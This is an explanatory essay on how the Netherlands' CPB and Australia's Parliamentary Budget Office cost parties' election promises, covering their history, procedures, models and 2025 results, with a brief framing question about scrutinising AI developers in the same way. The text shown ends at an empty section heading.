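# Independent costing of election manifestos in the Netherlands and Australia, and whether AI developers could be scrutinised the same way

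## What election costing is and why two countries do it

Election costing means estimating what parties' promises would add to or take from the public budget. In the Netherlands, a state bureau called the CPB Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis has done this since 1986 for parties that ask, and it publishes the results in the weeks before the vote. In Australia, the federal parliament's Parliamentary Budget Office (PBO) has costed policies for members of parliament since 2012, and it reports on the major parties' promises after the vote. Both offices are publicly funded and decide their own findings. The two schemes also bear on whether companies that build the most capable AI models could face similar scrutiny of their plans. The Dutch case is more suggestive here because many parties have taken part even though no law compels them to.

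A party can promise more than the budget allows and lose few votes for it, because few voters can check the figures. Bos and Teulings (2011), in *Evaluating election platforms*, explain why voters and parties don't solve this problem on their own. Working out what a manifesto would cost takes time and skill, and others can then use the result without repeating the work, so each voter has reason to leave the job to someone else. The parties could supply the figures, but they benefit from assumptions about the economy that make their plans look better. Voters may therefore distrust even accurate figures from a party, so a careful party gets no credit unless someone voters trust confirms its figures.

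Complaints about vague election promises predate independent costing. In 1972 a Dutch economics journal asked the seven major parties to write essays on inflation, incomes, jobs, growth and land use, and its editors accused politicians of seducing voters with vague promises. Opposition parties find it particularly hard to cost their plans because they have no ministry to do it for them. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy (2022) observes that they often make promises that they find untenable once in government.

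Governments around the world already cost their own proposals. Election costing extends the method to every party that wants it and gives the work to a body outside political control. Bos and Teulings expect the second change to be harder. They cite Hungary, whose new fiscal council came to an abrupt end, to argue that such a body is most vulnerable when its findings have political consequences. Both men worked at the CPB, Teulings as its director, so they are defending a practice they took part in. They concede that nobody can properly measure the effect of Dutch costing, because nobody can observe the same elections without it.

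### One tax cut, costed

An invented country has a budget deficit of 15 billion euros. If policy does not change, forecasters expect the deficit to reach 20 billion in four years, mostly because pensions and care will cost more as the population ages. That forecast is the baseline. A party promises to cut income tax rates, which would save 10 million taxpayers an average of 500 euros a year.

The first step is to multiply 10 million by 500 euros, which gives 5 billion. Some people respond to the lower rates straight away by declaring income they would have hidden or taking an extra shift, which brings back 0.5 billion. The direct effect is therefore a loss of 4.5 billion, and the deficit in year four becomes 24.5 billion. Then the wider economy reacts. Households spend part of their gain, shops hire staff, and the government collects more sales tax and pays fewer unemployment benefits. If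 this knock-on effect is worth 1 billion, the deficit falls to 23.5 billion, which is 3.5 billion above the baseline.

Dutch economists call the figure before the economy reacts *ex ante* and the figure afterwards *ex post*. According to Bolhuis (2018), *Van woord tot akkoord*, a doctoral thesis on three decades of CPB costings, the *ex post* figure includes the budgetary effects of economic changes, such as rising tax receipts from growth, and the *ex ante* figure leaves them out. The distinction is a little less strict in practice. Bos and Teulings include some behaviour in the *ex ante* figure, such as tax evasion, or changes in how much people work that the CPB's model of the whole economy does not capture.

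The direct effect is the more reliable estimate because it rests mainly on a known tax base. The knock-on effect depends on a model and on the final year counted. For instance, a cut in unemployment benefits lowers consumer spending at first, so weaker sales tax receipts may offset much of the saving. Years later, when more people have taken jobs, the same cut reduces the deficit.

The baseline also causes confusion. The CPB's *Keuzes in Kaart 2027-2030* (2025) projects that yearly Dutch health spending would rise by about 16 billion euros over the next government's term if policy did not change. (The title means "choices mapped"; the English editions are called *Charted Choices*.) Under the measures submitted by the conservative-liberal VVD, spending would rise by 6.4 billion. A patient might call that an increase, while the costing records a cut of nearly 10 billion relative to unchanged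 policy. Both descriptions are correct, so a party under attack can use whichever suits it.

The CPB largely ignores whether ministries could carry out a party's measures in time, even where it thinks they could not, because it wants to show what parties intend. A costing is therefore not a prediction of what will happen if a party wins. The CPB considers costings useful mainly for comparing parties.

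### The Dutch bureau

The Dutch cabinet decided to create the CPB on 3 September 1945, and the bureau started work twelve days later under Jan Tinbergen, a pioneer of mathematical models of the economy who later won a Nobel prize. A law of 21 April 1947 gave it a legal basis. Its Dutch name, Centraal Planbureau (Central Planning Bureau), is misleading because it has never done central planning. According to the CPB, its founders debated whether it should advise on policy or only analyse its effects, and firmly chose analysis.

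The bureau is part of the Ministry of Economic Affairs, which pays for it and whose minister appoints its director. According to the CPB, at most a fifth of its budget may come from outside assignments, which only public bodies may commission. The *Aanwijzingen voor de Planbureaus* (2012), a set of rules published in the government gazette, the Staatscourant, forbids ministers to give instructions on research methods or the content of reports. The minister can still, within reason, require the yearly programme to include particular work, and the rules do not protect the bureau from budget cuts.

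The bureau's independence has less legal protection than its standing would suggest. According to the explanatory notes to the rules, the 1947 law deals mostly with an annual economic plan and hardly with how the bureau functions. The prime minister issued the rules as a regulation, so a successor could presumably rewrite them without passing a law. The CPB's *How we operate* lists other safeguards, including an outside advisory committee, a scientific review every three to five years, and a statute that designates the CPB as an independent fiscal institute, a status for which EU law sets standards of independence. Still, much of the protection seems to come from custom and from the trouble a minister would face for interfering.

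Dutch parties volunteered for platform costing. Before the election of 21 May 1986, the three largest, the Labour party PvdA, the Christian Democratic CDA and the VVD, asked the CPB to report in confidence on the economic parts of their draft platforms. Together they held 128 of the 150 seats in the lower house. Bolhuis notes that the whole report was 16 typed pages.

The parties released their own results during the campaign, and the CPB set the three side by side after the election. This is consistent with both accounts of the timing. Albers (2021), in *‘Je telt pas mee als je “meetelt”’*, a history thesis based on newspapers and archives, found that each party presented its own results to the press before the election, a week apart, with the PvdA first on 2 May. Bolhuis describes three confidential papers that the CPB published right after the election.

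The unemployment figures that voters saw also differed somewhat from the bureau's. The economist Flip de Kam described that summer, in *Willen de echte werklozen opstaan?* (De Kam, 1986), how the parties had arrived at them. The baseline put registered unemployment in 1990 at 675,000. The CPB's model deducted 140,000 for the PvdA's plans, 65,000 for the CDA's and 30,000 for the VVD's. By his account, every party wanted to show about half a million, so they deducted more by hand for part-time jobs, apprenticeships and training schemes until they got there. The headline figures were 470,000, 510,000 and 520,000, which narrowed the gap between the PvdA and the VVD from 110,000 to 50,000. The CPB's cautions went almost unnoticed. De Kam still thought the exercise was pure gain for voters, because it had forced politicians to make unusually clear and quantified statements.

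Albers gives four main reasons why parties volunteered to have their manifestos costed. Unemployment was high, and the public expected detailed plans to tackle it. The CPB's models already dominated economic debate. The PvdA wanted to look fit to govern again. Finally, Dutch parties govern in coalitions, and coalition negotiations had grown more detailed, so a party that campaigned on an unrealistic plan would have to drop it in front of its own voters within weeks of the election. Albers is sceptical of a rival explanation that credits the quality of Dutch economic journalism. The coalition argument seems the most durable of the four, since it applies at every Dutch election, with or without a crisis.

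In 1989 the CPB itself published the results for four parties before the vote. It has produced an edition for every general election since, except the one in January 2003, when a government collapse left too little time. Bolhuis writes that until 2010 it was the only publicly funded institute in the world that openly analysed national parties' platforms at the parties' request. He counts Australia among the countries that followed.

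### The Australian office

Before 2012, the Charter of Budget Honesty Act 1998 made the heads of the Treasury and the Department of Finance responsible for costing election policies. They did this only on request, during the campaign, and for policies that the government or the opposition had already announced. The opposition had no official body that would cost a draft policy in private, and its requests went to departments that served the government.

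Australia's parliament created the Parliamentary Budget Office (PBO) in 2012, after a row over the opposition's sums in the 2010 campaign. The finance minister, Penny Wong, gave that row as a reason for the bill in an openly partisan statement, *Parliamentary Budget Office Legislation Introduced*. She also cited the unanimous recommendations of a parliamentary committee, so the idea had support beyond the government. The PBO is a department of parliament, funded from the federal budget, and the *Parliamentary Budget Office* entry in the Australian Government's official directory places it outside every minister's portfolio. Its head, the Parliamentary Budget Officer, holds a statutory post and works under the presiding officers of the two chambers. A parliamentary committee oversees the office and can request an independent review after each election, according to the Parliamentary Budget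 Office. When the committee released the latest review, its chair said that the office remained highly regarded after 13 years, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Independent post-election review of the Parliamentary Budget Office released* (2026). The PBO has a firmer legal footing than the CPB because no minister stands above it and changing its functions would take an act of parliament.

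Outside the caretaker period, the weeks around an election when the government makes no major new decisions, any senator or member of the House of Representatives can ask Australia's Parliamentary Budget Office to cost a policy. The requester can direct the office to keep both the request and the costing confidential (Parliamentary Budget Office, *Department Overview*, 2023). A party can therefore have a policy costed and drop it if it is too expensive, without the public knowing.

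The second part is a duty to publish a report on the parties' promises after each general election. In *Foreword*, PBO head Reinhardt (2025) calls this report a standing record that holds the parties to account. The Parliamentary Budget Office's *2025 Election Commitments Report* (2025) appeared on 20 June, about seven weeks after the vote. It measures 637 promises against the official budget forecast issued just before the election. The promises came from Labor, the Coalition and the Greens, whose inclusion was compulsory, and from Helen Haines, an independent member who chose to be included. A report published after the election cannot help anyone decide how to vote, so any discipline it exerts must come beforehand, because parties know the figures will be published.

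### How far each scheme is voluntary

Costing is entirely voluntary in the Netherlands. A party that submits nothing breaks no rule, and Lezerij reported that only ten of the 27 parties on the ballot in October 2025 had their platforms costed. Australia's system is only partly voluntary, because a party can choose whether to request a confidential costing, but a major party cannot keep its promises out of the post-election report.

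| | Netherlands (CPB) | Australia (PBO) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must take part | Nobody | Nobody before the vote. Afterwards the report must cover the major parties; minor parties and independents can opt in |
| What the office costs | A list of measures that the party submits, which can differ from its published manifesto | Single policies on request; after the vote, all promises that are public, specific and large enough to matter to the budget |
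| Whether drafts are secret | Yes, the CPB works with each party in confidence until publication | Yes, if the requester says so and asks before the caretaker period |
| When results appear | Before the vote, usually by a few weeks | Confidential costings when the requester releases them, if ever; the Election Commitments Report after the vote |

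## How the Dutch bureau costs a platform

A Dutch party that wants its platform costed sends the CPB a list of measures, each specific enough to price, rather than its manifesto. Ten parties did this for the twelfth edition of *Charted Choices*, published in October 2025. The last 140 or so of its 308 pages list each party's measures, with an amount for nearly every one.

The list is usually much more specific than the manifesto. A manifesto can simply promise smaller classes, but for GroenLinks-PvdA, the alliance of the Greens and Labour, the CPB recorded extra money for primary schools to reduce classes to 21 pupils, only at schools with many disadvantaged children and in classes with new teachers. This would cost 0.3 billion euros in 2030 and 0.5 billion a year in the long run. A promise that is not on the list does not affect the figures, however prominent it is in the campaign.

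### Fourteen weeks from memo to publication

Each round opens with a start memo, in which the bureau sets out the rules, the timetable and the indicators it will report. The CPB's *Startnotitie Keuzes in Kaart 2025-2028* (2023) offered costing to every party that had won seats in the lower house at the previous election. It also pointed parties to official studies that had already estimated the effects of policy options, including a Finance Ministry list of possible savings and tax changes. Parties could choose from these options or submit others.

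The 2023 election came early because the cabinet had fallen, so the timetable was tighter than usual. The 2025 edition followed the same main steps.

| Date in 2023 | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 August | CPB publishes the start memo |
| 4 August | CPB meets the parties |
| 9 August | Deadline for parties to sign up |
| 17 August | CPB publishes the forecast that serves as the baseline |
| 21 August, noon | Parties submit their lists of measures |
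| 14–18 September | CPB discusses each list with the party |
| 26 September | CPB reports the direct effects to each party |
| 29 September | Parties submit their definitive lists |
| 23 October | CPB reports the full results, including knock-on effects |
| 25 October | Last marginal changes |
| 3 November | CPB sends each party a draft text to check for factual errors |
| 6 November | Parties respond |
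| 8 November | Publication and press conference |
| 22 November | Election |

Parties had only four days between seeing the baseline and submitting their lists. Some had not yet held the conferences at which members vote on the manifesto, and the CPB accepted that their lists would still change. It wanted the lists in August anyway so that it could start on the bulk of the work.

The longest stage is the questioning. Each party has one contact person at the bureau, who handles questions in both directions. If a party wants to "reform childcare", the bureau needs to know how many free days, for children of what age, from what year, and whether both parents must work. In 2025 the CPB offered more help with these details than before, because parties often find it hard to foresee a design's effects. Under its rule, the party states the aim and the bureau helps only with the design. That rule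 must be hard to follow in practice, since the design often determines who pays.

Once the measures are concrete, the party gets a report of their direct effects and a meeting about it. It can then make limited changes, such as shrinking a tax cut that turned out too expensive or adding a measure to reach an intended result. After seeing the full results, it can make changes again, still before voters see any results. In 2023 parties had three days for the first round of changes and two for the second.

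The CPB does all of this in secret and does not announce which parties are taking part. When it needs advice from the tax authority or a ministry, it describes the measure without naming the party. If a party leaks, the bureau reserves the right to respond publicly. The one exception to this secrecy in 2025 was for the PBL Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, a sister institute that analysed climate and nitrogen measures. Its staff joined some of the meetings with parties.

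The CPB defends the secrecy by arguing that costing sometimes reveals effects a party did not intend, and that a party will discuss these frankly only in private. It counts the changes parties then make among the main benefits of the exercise. Voters therefore see the final list but none of the drafts. Parties may also withdraw at any time. In principle, a party could see poor results in late October and leave, and the public would learn only that it was missing from the publication.

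### What may go on the list

A measure must change the budget by at least 0.2 billion euros to be costed. The minimum was 0.1 billion in 2021. The CPB (2023) doubled it to keep the work manageable before that year's early election, and kept the higher figure in 2025. Dutch public spending was about 553 billion euros in the 2026 figures, so the minimum is less than 0.04 per cent of the total, but it still excludes much of what candidates talk about. In 2023 parties could combine small spending increases into one collective item of 0.2 billion.

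The national government must also be able to carry out the measure by itself. A party may campaign to change European farm subsidies, but the bureau will not cost that proposal. The bureau does accept agreements with municipalities or private organisations under certain conditions. GroenLinks-PvdA, for example, listed 0.4 billion euros to raise the pay of care workers on low and middle incomes through such an agreement.

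The CPB sets maximums for unspecified cuts to the civil service and to subsidies, because nobody can trace the consequences of a cut that names no target. Without these limits, any party could balance its books by promising to save a few billion on "bureaucracy". This may be the most useful of the CPB's rules, because it removes the easiest way to avoid a hard choice.

The bureau is far more lenient about timing. It checks in broad terms whether a measure is possible, then assumes that the government phases it in over four years, even where the tax authority and the benefit agencies would need far longer to rebuild their systems. In 2023 the CPB explained that a stricter test would give its own judgement too much influence over what parties propose. It leaves out only what is plainly impossible within the term, such as a complex infrastructure project, or a measure that clearly falls under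 European powers. Where risks are large, it reports them next to the amount. GroenLinks-PvdA proposed four free days of childcare a week for children under four and free after-school care for older ones. The bureau warned of legal risks, complexity and longer waiting lists, but still booked the plan at 2.6 billion euros in 2030, rising to 3.9 billion.

The CPB's costing of a coalition agreement is closer to a forecast than its costing of a platform. Because a government intends to carry out the agreement, the CPB takes account of when each measure can start. It also dropped the floor for the 2024 agreement.

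Proposals fare worst when they are sweeping and the CPB has never costed them before. The bureau reserved the right to refuse such proposals, and invited parties to submit them outside the election season. In 2025 it sometimes agreed on a simpler version with the party, and in a few cases it listed the measure without any amount.

The CPB costs many measures using its own standard assumptions. Parties that wanted to meet the new NATO spending norm by 2035 needed an extra 19.3 billion euros a year by then. A straight-line increase from 2026 gives 6.3 billion in 2030, so nearly every party had the same figure for defence. Unless a party specified otherwise, the CPB assumed that half would go to equipment and half to staff. For parties that wanted to reduce asylum migration, it assumed that applications would fall by either 5 or 10 per cent, depending on how many measures the party submitted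 and how strict they were, although it cited research that national policy has little influence on asylum migration. Such figures are crude, but parties can still be compared because the same assumptions apply to all of them.

### Mimosi, Micsim and Saffier

The bureau first estimates each measure's direct effect on the budget. Abolishing the allowance that helps people pay for health insurance, as GroenLinks-PvdA proposed, saves 8.4 billion euros. Lengthening unemployment benefit to a maximum of two years costs 0.5 billion. The CPB then relies mainly on three models to estimate how the whole package affects households, jobs and growth.

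Mimosi applies tax and benefit rules to households one at a time. The bureau enters a party's tax rates, credits, allowances and benefit levels, and the model calculates the change in each household's purchasing power. The bureau then reports the median change and the spread for five income groups, and estimates poverty in much the same way. The calculation assumes that people's circumstances stay fixed, so nobody changes jobs or works more hours. It also leaves out most taxes on wealth and all subsidies for things like home insulation. Energy taxes and VAT count only through the general price level, so the purchasing power figures don't reflect whether a family lives in a draughty house or a new flat.

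Micsim models the behaviour that Mimosi holds fixed. It estimates how many people would work, and for how many hours, once they had fully adjusted to changes in income tax, social contributions, allowances and social assistance. The CPB calls the result structural employment. For measures that Micsim cannot handle, such as a higher retirement age or minimum wage, the bureau uses estimates from published research. A change of 0.1 per cent in total hours equals about 8,400 full-time jobs, so GroenLinks-PvdA's package, which lowers structural employment by 3.0 per cent, would leave it some 250,000 jobs below the baseline. Hours grow by 5.8 per cent over ten years in the baseline, so total hours under this package would still be higher than they are now.

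Saffier is the model of the whole economy, and the source of the knock-on effects. The bureau feeds it:

- the changes in spending and taxes;
- the change in the number of people willing to work;
- the gap between what an employee costs and what the employee takes home;
- how well off people are on benefits compared with work;
- rents, house prices and investment in housing.

The bureau uses its Saffier model to project growth, wages, prices, employment and unemployment over the government's term, and their effects on the budget balance and the debt. It runs the model on the package as a whole, so the results don't show how much any single measure contributed.

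Wages connect many of these inputs. Employers pass on part of a tax increase through smaller pay rises, while employees recover part of a tax increase on themselves by demanding higher pay. Lower benefits leave people worse off if they lose their jobs, so workers settle for less pay. The VVD wanted both lower taxes on workers and lower benefits, and each pushes wages down in Saffier. The CPB found that negotiated wages would rise 0.4 percentage points a year more slowly than in the baseline. Inflation would be 0.2 points lower, which makes up for part of the loss. Lower wages also bring in less income tax, so the knock-on effect of the VVD's plans on the budget balance is slightly negative.

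The CPB fitted most of its models to past data, and they work best for modest changes to existing policy. Volt, a pro-European party, proposed abolishing employers' social contributions and nearly all allowances and tax credits. The CPB projected that negotiated wages would grow by 5.5 per cent a year under Volt's plans, against 3.3 per cent in the baseline. The Netherlands has no recent experience of such an overhaul, and the CPB warns that uncertainty is unusually large in these cases. Its economists can override a model when they distrust the output. Other economists dispute parts of the models, but the CPB uses the same models for every party.

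### GroenLinks-PvdA: 45.3 billion more, and a smaller deficit

Under GroenLinks-PvdA's list, yearly public spending would be 45.3 billion euros higher in 2030 than in 2026. Of that increase, 30.4 billion is in the baseline and would happen anyway. The CPB puts the party's own contribution at the remaining 15.0 billion (14.9 billion if calculated from the rounded figures). All amounts are in 2026 prices.

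Taxes work the same way. Policy changes raise them by 24.9 billion euros including the baseline, and by 13.2 billion without it. It is tempting to subtract 24.9 from 45.3 and conclude that the party leaves a hole of 20 billion. That would be wrong, because the tax figure covers only changes that politicians make. Revenue also grows by itself when the economy grows, and this growth is missing from the 24.9 billion. Only the differences from the baseline can be compared:

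13.2 billion in extra taxes − 15.0 billion in extra spending = −1.8 billion

The direct effect is to increase the deficit by 1.8 billion euros. Dutch GDP is somewhat above 1,200 billion euros, so the increase is between 0.1 and 0.2 per cent of GDP, which the CPB reports as 0.1 per cent.

The subtraction gives the CPB's figure for seven or eight of the ten parties, and for most of the others it is off by only a tenth of a percentage point. The exception is JA21, a conservative party that wanted large tax cuts. Its spending is 6.1 billion below the baseline and its taxes are 13.7 billion below, which leaves a gap of 7.6 billion, or about 0.6 per cent of GDP. The CPB reports a direct effect of 0.9 per cent, presumably because the tax figures ignore delays in payment and the rush to act before a new rate starts, while the official budget balance reflects both.

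Definitions also affect what counts as spending. GroenLinks-PvdA would abolish the health insurance allowance and two child benefits, which together cost 17.6 billion euros, and introduce a tax credit that the state pays out to people who owe too little tax to use it. The bureau counts only the part paid out, 4.0 billion in 2030, as spending and the rest as a tax cut. As a result, the party's social security spending ends up 4.7 billion below the baseline, which on its own could be mistaken for a cut to the welfare state. The platform in fact raises the minimum wage and the benefits linked to it by 5.7 per cent, and poverty falls from 2.6 to 1.6 per cent of the population.

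European statistical rules count the whole credit as spending. The long-term tables follow those rules, so GroenLinks-PvdA's public spending and taxes both look 2.6 per cent of GDP higher there, while the balance is unchanged.

As the economy reacts, extra spending on defence, schools, transport and care raises growth by 0.3 percentage points a year, and unemployment in 2030 is 3.2 per cent instead of 4.4. The state collects more income tax and VAT and pays out less in unemployment benefits. Businesses bear most of the new taxes, which in the short run mainly reduce investment, and investment yields little tax anyway. These knock-on effects improve the budget balance by 0.4 per cent of GDP. This outweighs the direct effect, so the deficit is 2.3 per cent instead of the 2.5 per cent in the baseline.

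So a party that spends more than it raises ends up with a smaller deficit. This result depends entirely on the knock-on effect, which is the less certain part, and fades after 2030. With fewer people working and wealthier households spending less, public debt reaches 130 per cent of GDP in 2060, against 126 in the baseline. The difference in the 2030 deficit, 0.2 per cent of GDP, is also too small to mean much. The CPB's *Keuzes in Kaart 2025-2028* (2023) advises readers to look at the direction and relative size of the differences between parties, and the plan is best read as roughly neutral for the deficit.

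### The VVD's health care cut

Together, the VVD's health plans cut spending only relative to the CPB's baseline, which assumes no new policy. Public health spending is 119.8 billion euros in the 2026 figures. By 2030 it would reach 135.8 billion under the baseline and 126.1 billion under the VVD's plans. Yearly growth after inflation would be 1.3 per cent instead of 3.2 per cent. The CPB's chapter comparing parties gives the change from 2026, +6.4 billion, while its chapter on the VVD gives the difference from the baseline, −9.7 billion.

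All ten parties would spend more on health in 2030 than in 2026, from €6.4 billion more under the VVD to €17.9 billion more under GroenLinks-PvdA. Almost all of them would still spend less than the baseline. Dutch News' *How do Dutch political parties aim to boost spending on defence?* (2025) was therefore correct by that measure when it reported on 10 October, 19 days before the election, that almost all ten planned health care cuts to help pay for defence.

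The oddest case is the deductible, the amount patients pay each year before their insurance covers the rest. It was 385 euros in 2025, but the baseline includes existing plans to lower it to 170 euros by 2030. The VVD and three other parties wanted 440 euros. Another four wanted to keep it at 385 euros, and because that is above the baseline, the CPB lists them among the parties that raise the deductible and credits them with the savings.

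The VVD would scrap publicly funded help with housework, and spending under the law that covers such support would fall 2.1 billion euros below its 2026 level. Other savings would come mostly after the first four years. The party would stop adding new treatments to the basic insurance package if they make care more expensive, which would save 0.5 billion in 2030 and 7.7 billion a year in the long run. The bureau was unsure of this estimate, so it capped the saving at half of the spending growth it attributes to rising incomes and other factors. It also said that the quality of care would improve much more slowly and that people with money could buy the excluded treatments themselves.

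### Beyond the four-year budget

In 2023 the bureau dropped its long-term indicators for lack of time. A separate PBL report covered climate and nitrogen, but only five parties took part in it, according to the CPB's *Charted Choices 2025-2028*. The 2025 edition restored the long-term indicators and covered climate and nitrogen for all ten parties. It also added or expanded analysis of the business climate, security of income, access to care, and the balance between paid work, unpaid work and free time.

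Looking ahead to 2060 changes how some parties compare. JA21 has the largest deficit of the ten in 2030, at 3.6 per cent of GDP, but by 2060 its debt is 114 per cent of GDP, well below the 126 per cent in the baseline. From 2031 the party would raise tax brackets and household allowances in line with prices instead of wages, so each year people would pay a little more tax and get a little less support than they otherwise would. NSC, a centrist party founded in 2023, would have looked better than JA21 in a four-year costing because its 2030 deficit is much smaller, at 2.6 per cent, but its debt reaches 154 per cent by 2060. It would not slow the growth of health spending after 2030, and its plans reduce the amount of paid work.

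Because no one can know the debt in 2060, the CPB runs many simulations and reports the median, as well as how often debt exceeds 60 and 100 per cent of GDP. Debt exceeds 100 per cent of GDP in 75 per cent of the simulations in the baseline, and in 60 per cent under the VVD's plans.

The bureau made an exception to the 0.2 billion floor for climate and nitrogen measures, because a rule such as a limit on cows per hectare may cut pollution a great deal while costing the treasury very little. It accepted such rules if they were binding and had a direct and significant effect on emissions. The PBL estimated greenhouse gas emissions in 2040 and ammonia emissions from farming in 2035, and noted where production would probably move abroad and pollute there instead. It expected this to happen on a relatively large scale under the platforms of GroenLinks-PvdA, Volt and the liberal party D66.

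The climate baseline only includes policy up to spring 2025, so it leaves out a later decision to suspend the carbon levy on industry. Six parties promised to abolish the levy, some with an exception for waste incinerators. The costing therefore counts abolition as an increase in emissions, although the government was already moving to suspend the levy.

Work and free time are harder to put on one scale, and the CPB did not combine them. Under GroenLinks-PvdA, people do less paid work and have more time for other things. Under the VVD, they work more, and cuts to care leave relatives to provide more of it unpaid. Earlier editions would have shown mainly the employment figures.

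### The five-point scale

To make ten parties comparable at a glance, the CPB rates nine indicators against the baseline on a five-point scale: two arrows up, one arrow up, no real change, one arrow down, two arrows down. It publishes the cut-offs for five of the indicators.

| Change from the baseline | No real change | One arrow | Two arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget balance in 2030, % of GDP | less than 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.8 or more |
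| Public debt in 2060, % of GDP | less than 10 | 10 to 30 | 30 or more |
| Economic growth, % a year | less than 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.4 or more |
| Median purchasing power, % a year | less than 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1.5 or more |
| Structural employment in hours, % | less than 1 | 1 to 3 | 3 or more |

GroenLinks-PvdA improves median purchasing power by 1.7 per cent a year, which earns two arrows, while the VVD's 0.2 per cent counts as no real change. The scale keeps readers from making much of tiny differences, but it exaggerates those that fall on either side of a threshold. Structural employment falls by 3.0 per cent under GroenLinks-PvdA, which gets two arrows, and by 2.9 per cent under Volt, which gets one. The VVD and JA21 get one arrow each for reducing the debt in 2060, though the VVD reduces it by 20 per cent of GDP and JA21 by 12.

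For climate, nitrogen, education and housing supply, the bureau publishes arrows for each party instead of figures. It says that two arrows for climate mean at least 20 million tonnes less greenhouse gas in 2040 than in the baseline, which would bring emissions about 80 per cent below their 1990 level instead of 70. It gives no equivalent figure for housing. In 2026, after the CPB had assessed the new government's plans in the same way, members of parliament asked whether a single arrow for housing supply meant that the country would miss its target of 100,000 new homes a year. The CPB replied that the indicator was qualitative and that it could not say how many homes the plans would produce.

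## How the Australian office costs promises

Australia's Parliamentary Budget Office (PBO) covers less than the CPB. It estimates how promises would affect the federal budget, but does not rate parties on growth, housing or emissions. The dispute over the opposition's costings in 2010 helps explain why the PBO does most of its costing in private.

### The 2010 dispute

The Coalition, an alliance of the Liberal and National parties, fought that election from opposition under Tony Abbott. It said its promises would improve the budget by A$11.5 billion over four years, but it avoided the official costing process, which a Coalition government had set up in 1998. According to the news site Crikey, the Coalition risked looking as if it had something to hide, but if it had submitted its figures, Treasury might have found flaws in them before the vote.

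Neither side won the 76 seats needed for a majority, so a few independents would decide who governed. Three of them, Tony Windsor, Rob Oakeshott and Bob Katter, met the Treasury secretary, Ken Henry, for briefings on both sides' costings, SBS reported. Treasury thought the Coalition's plans would improve the budget by only A$860 million to A$4.5 billion, according to Crikey. Depending on which end of that range is used, the gap is either of these:

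11.5 − 4.5 = A$7.0 billion

11.5 − 0.86 = A$10.6 billion

This is why accounts of the "black hole" differ on its size. Labor, the governing party, had made a much smaller error in the other direction, understating the improvement under its own policies by A$62 million, according to the Associated Press (2010).

Some of the Coalition's mistakes were elementary. It planned to sell Medibank Private, a state-owned health insurer, and counted the interest the government would save by paying off debt but forgot the dividends it would lose. In *Coalition costings* (2010), which drew on Treasury's list of errors, the economics journalist Peter Martin compared this to selling a rental property without noticing that the rent will stop. *Labor's costings broadly check out*, a 2019 article in The Conversation, adds double counting, savings calculated over the wrong period and spending from funds that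 had no money in them. Crikey thought some of the other disagreements were fair enough, given the Coalition's limited resources.

This emerged after voters had cast their ballots but before the independents chose a government. Windsor said the gap cast doubt on whether he could support the Coalition. Another independent, Andrew Wilkie, backed Labor, a decision Martin linked to the costings. The dispute may therefore have influenced who governed, though the independents also had other demands.

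One of those demands was for a budget office. According to Parkinson (2026), *Independent post-election review of the Parliamentary Budget Office 2025-26*, the members who kept Julia Gillard's minority Labor government in power set out their parliamentary reforms in a ten-page annex to their agreement with it. A parliamentary committee began designing the office in November 2010, legislation followed in 2011, and the office opened in 2012 with A$24.9 million for its first four years.

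Gillard had argued in 2005 that all members should have fair access to budget projections, and the Liberal Malcolm Turnbull made a similar case in 2011, both while in opposition. Parkinson concludes that it took members from outside the traditional parties, holding the balance of power, to get the office built. A government already has departments to cost its policies, so it gains little from giving its opponents the same service.

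### Costings in private

Section 64H of the Parliamentary Service Act 1999 lets a member of parliament request a costing outside the caretaker period, either personally or for their party. The request can be confidential, and it must set out the policy's design. For a new student payment, that would mean the rate, who qualifies, the income at which the payment starts to fall, the start date and whether the payment ends.

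Staff often ask the member to clarify what the policy is meant to do. They do not suggest improvements, because the office treats that as policy advice. A member can still ask for several versions and compare the results, and many do. In the parliament that ended with the May 2025 election, the office received almost 3,000 requests containing 6,100 options, of which it completed 5,713. It had 44 full-time equivalent staff at the end of 2025.

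The office depends on government departments for much of its data, so its requests could reveal an opposition party's secret plan to the government. Under an agreement signed in 2012, departments must supply what the office asks for within set timeframes and must not discuss its requests with their ministers' offices. The office is also exempt from freedom of information law.

A completed costing sets out the estimated effect on the budget, the method and the main assumptions. Two rules make it narrower than a Dutch one. The office must use the government's latest economic forecasts as its baseline, while the CPB produces its own. The office also generally estimates only the direct effect and describes any important knock-on effects in words.

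Parkinson cites four reasons the office gives for leaving knock-on effects out:

- they often arrive too late to matter within the usual budget period;
- their size and even their direction are uncertain;
- they depend on how the government pays for the policy, which a request often leaves open;
- the official forecasts already assume some growth from future reforms, so adding more could count it twice.

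Some parliamentarians want costings to include policies' wider economic effects. One complained that leaving them out penalises parties for taking pro-growth policies to an election. Parkinson left the practice unchanged, partly because a small office would struggle to do the modelling and partly because the results would draw it into political arguments. Including or excluding these effects can change how good a platform appears, as it did for GroenLinks-PvdA in 2025.

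Members complain more about waiting. The official median in 2024-25 was 15 working days per option, but that excludes time when the office was waiting for clarification or had put a request on hold. With that time included, the median was 22 days, and 307 options had been open for more than 60 days. When it has to choose between requests, the office prioritises non-government parties over government ones, and members who seldom use it. Some members described the office to Parkinson as a black box because they could not tell when an answer would come or how many requests were ahead of theirs.

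A party cannot openly use the service to attack a rival, because the office will not cost a policy attributed to another party unless that party takes part. If a member's request looks like a rival's policy, the member must present it as their own and supply their own details, and the office then costs the member's version.

A government tried to blur this distinction during the office's first election campaign. On 29 August 2013, Prime Minister Kevin Rudd and two ministers released confidential papers from the PBO, the Treasury and the Department of Finance, and claimed they revealed a A$10 billion hole in the Coalition's costings. Public servants rarely contradict a prime minister during a campaign, but all three bodies issued statements the same day that effectively disowned the figures, according to *Government Humiliated By Treasury And PBO On Coalition Costings* (2013).

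### Costings during the campaign

Different rules, set out in section 64J, apply once the caretaker period begins, usually when the House of Representatives is dissolved. Only an authorised member of a parliamentary party, or an independent member, can then request a new costing, and only of a policy that the party or member has already announced. The office publishes the request when it arrives and the answer as soon as it is ready. A party can go to the Treasury or the Department of Finance instead of the PBO, but not in addition to it.

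Nobody asked the PBO for such a costing in the 2022 or 2025 campaigns. A party that did so would have to commit to a policy before learning its official cost, and its opponents would learn the cost at the same time. It has little reason to take that risk when it can get a private costing earlier. Private requests that are unfinished when the campaign starts stay confidential, and the office keeps working on them until polling day. Members can also still make confidential requests for budget information during the campaign, but not for policy costings.

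Under the campaign rules, parties face the same choice the Coalition faced in 2010, and they have made the same decision. But an opposition now starts the campaign after three years of private costings.

### The report after the vote

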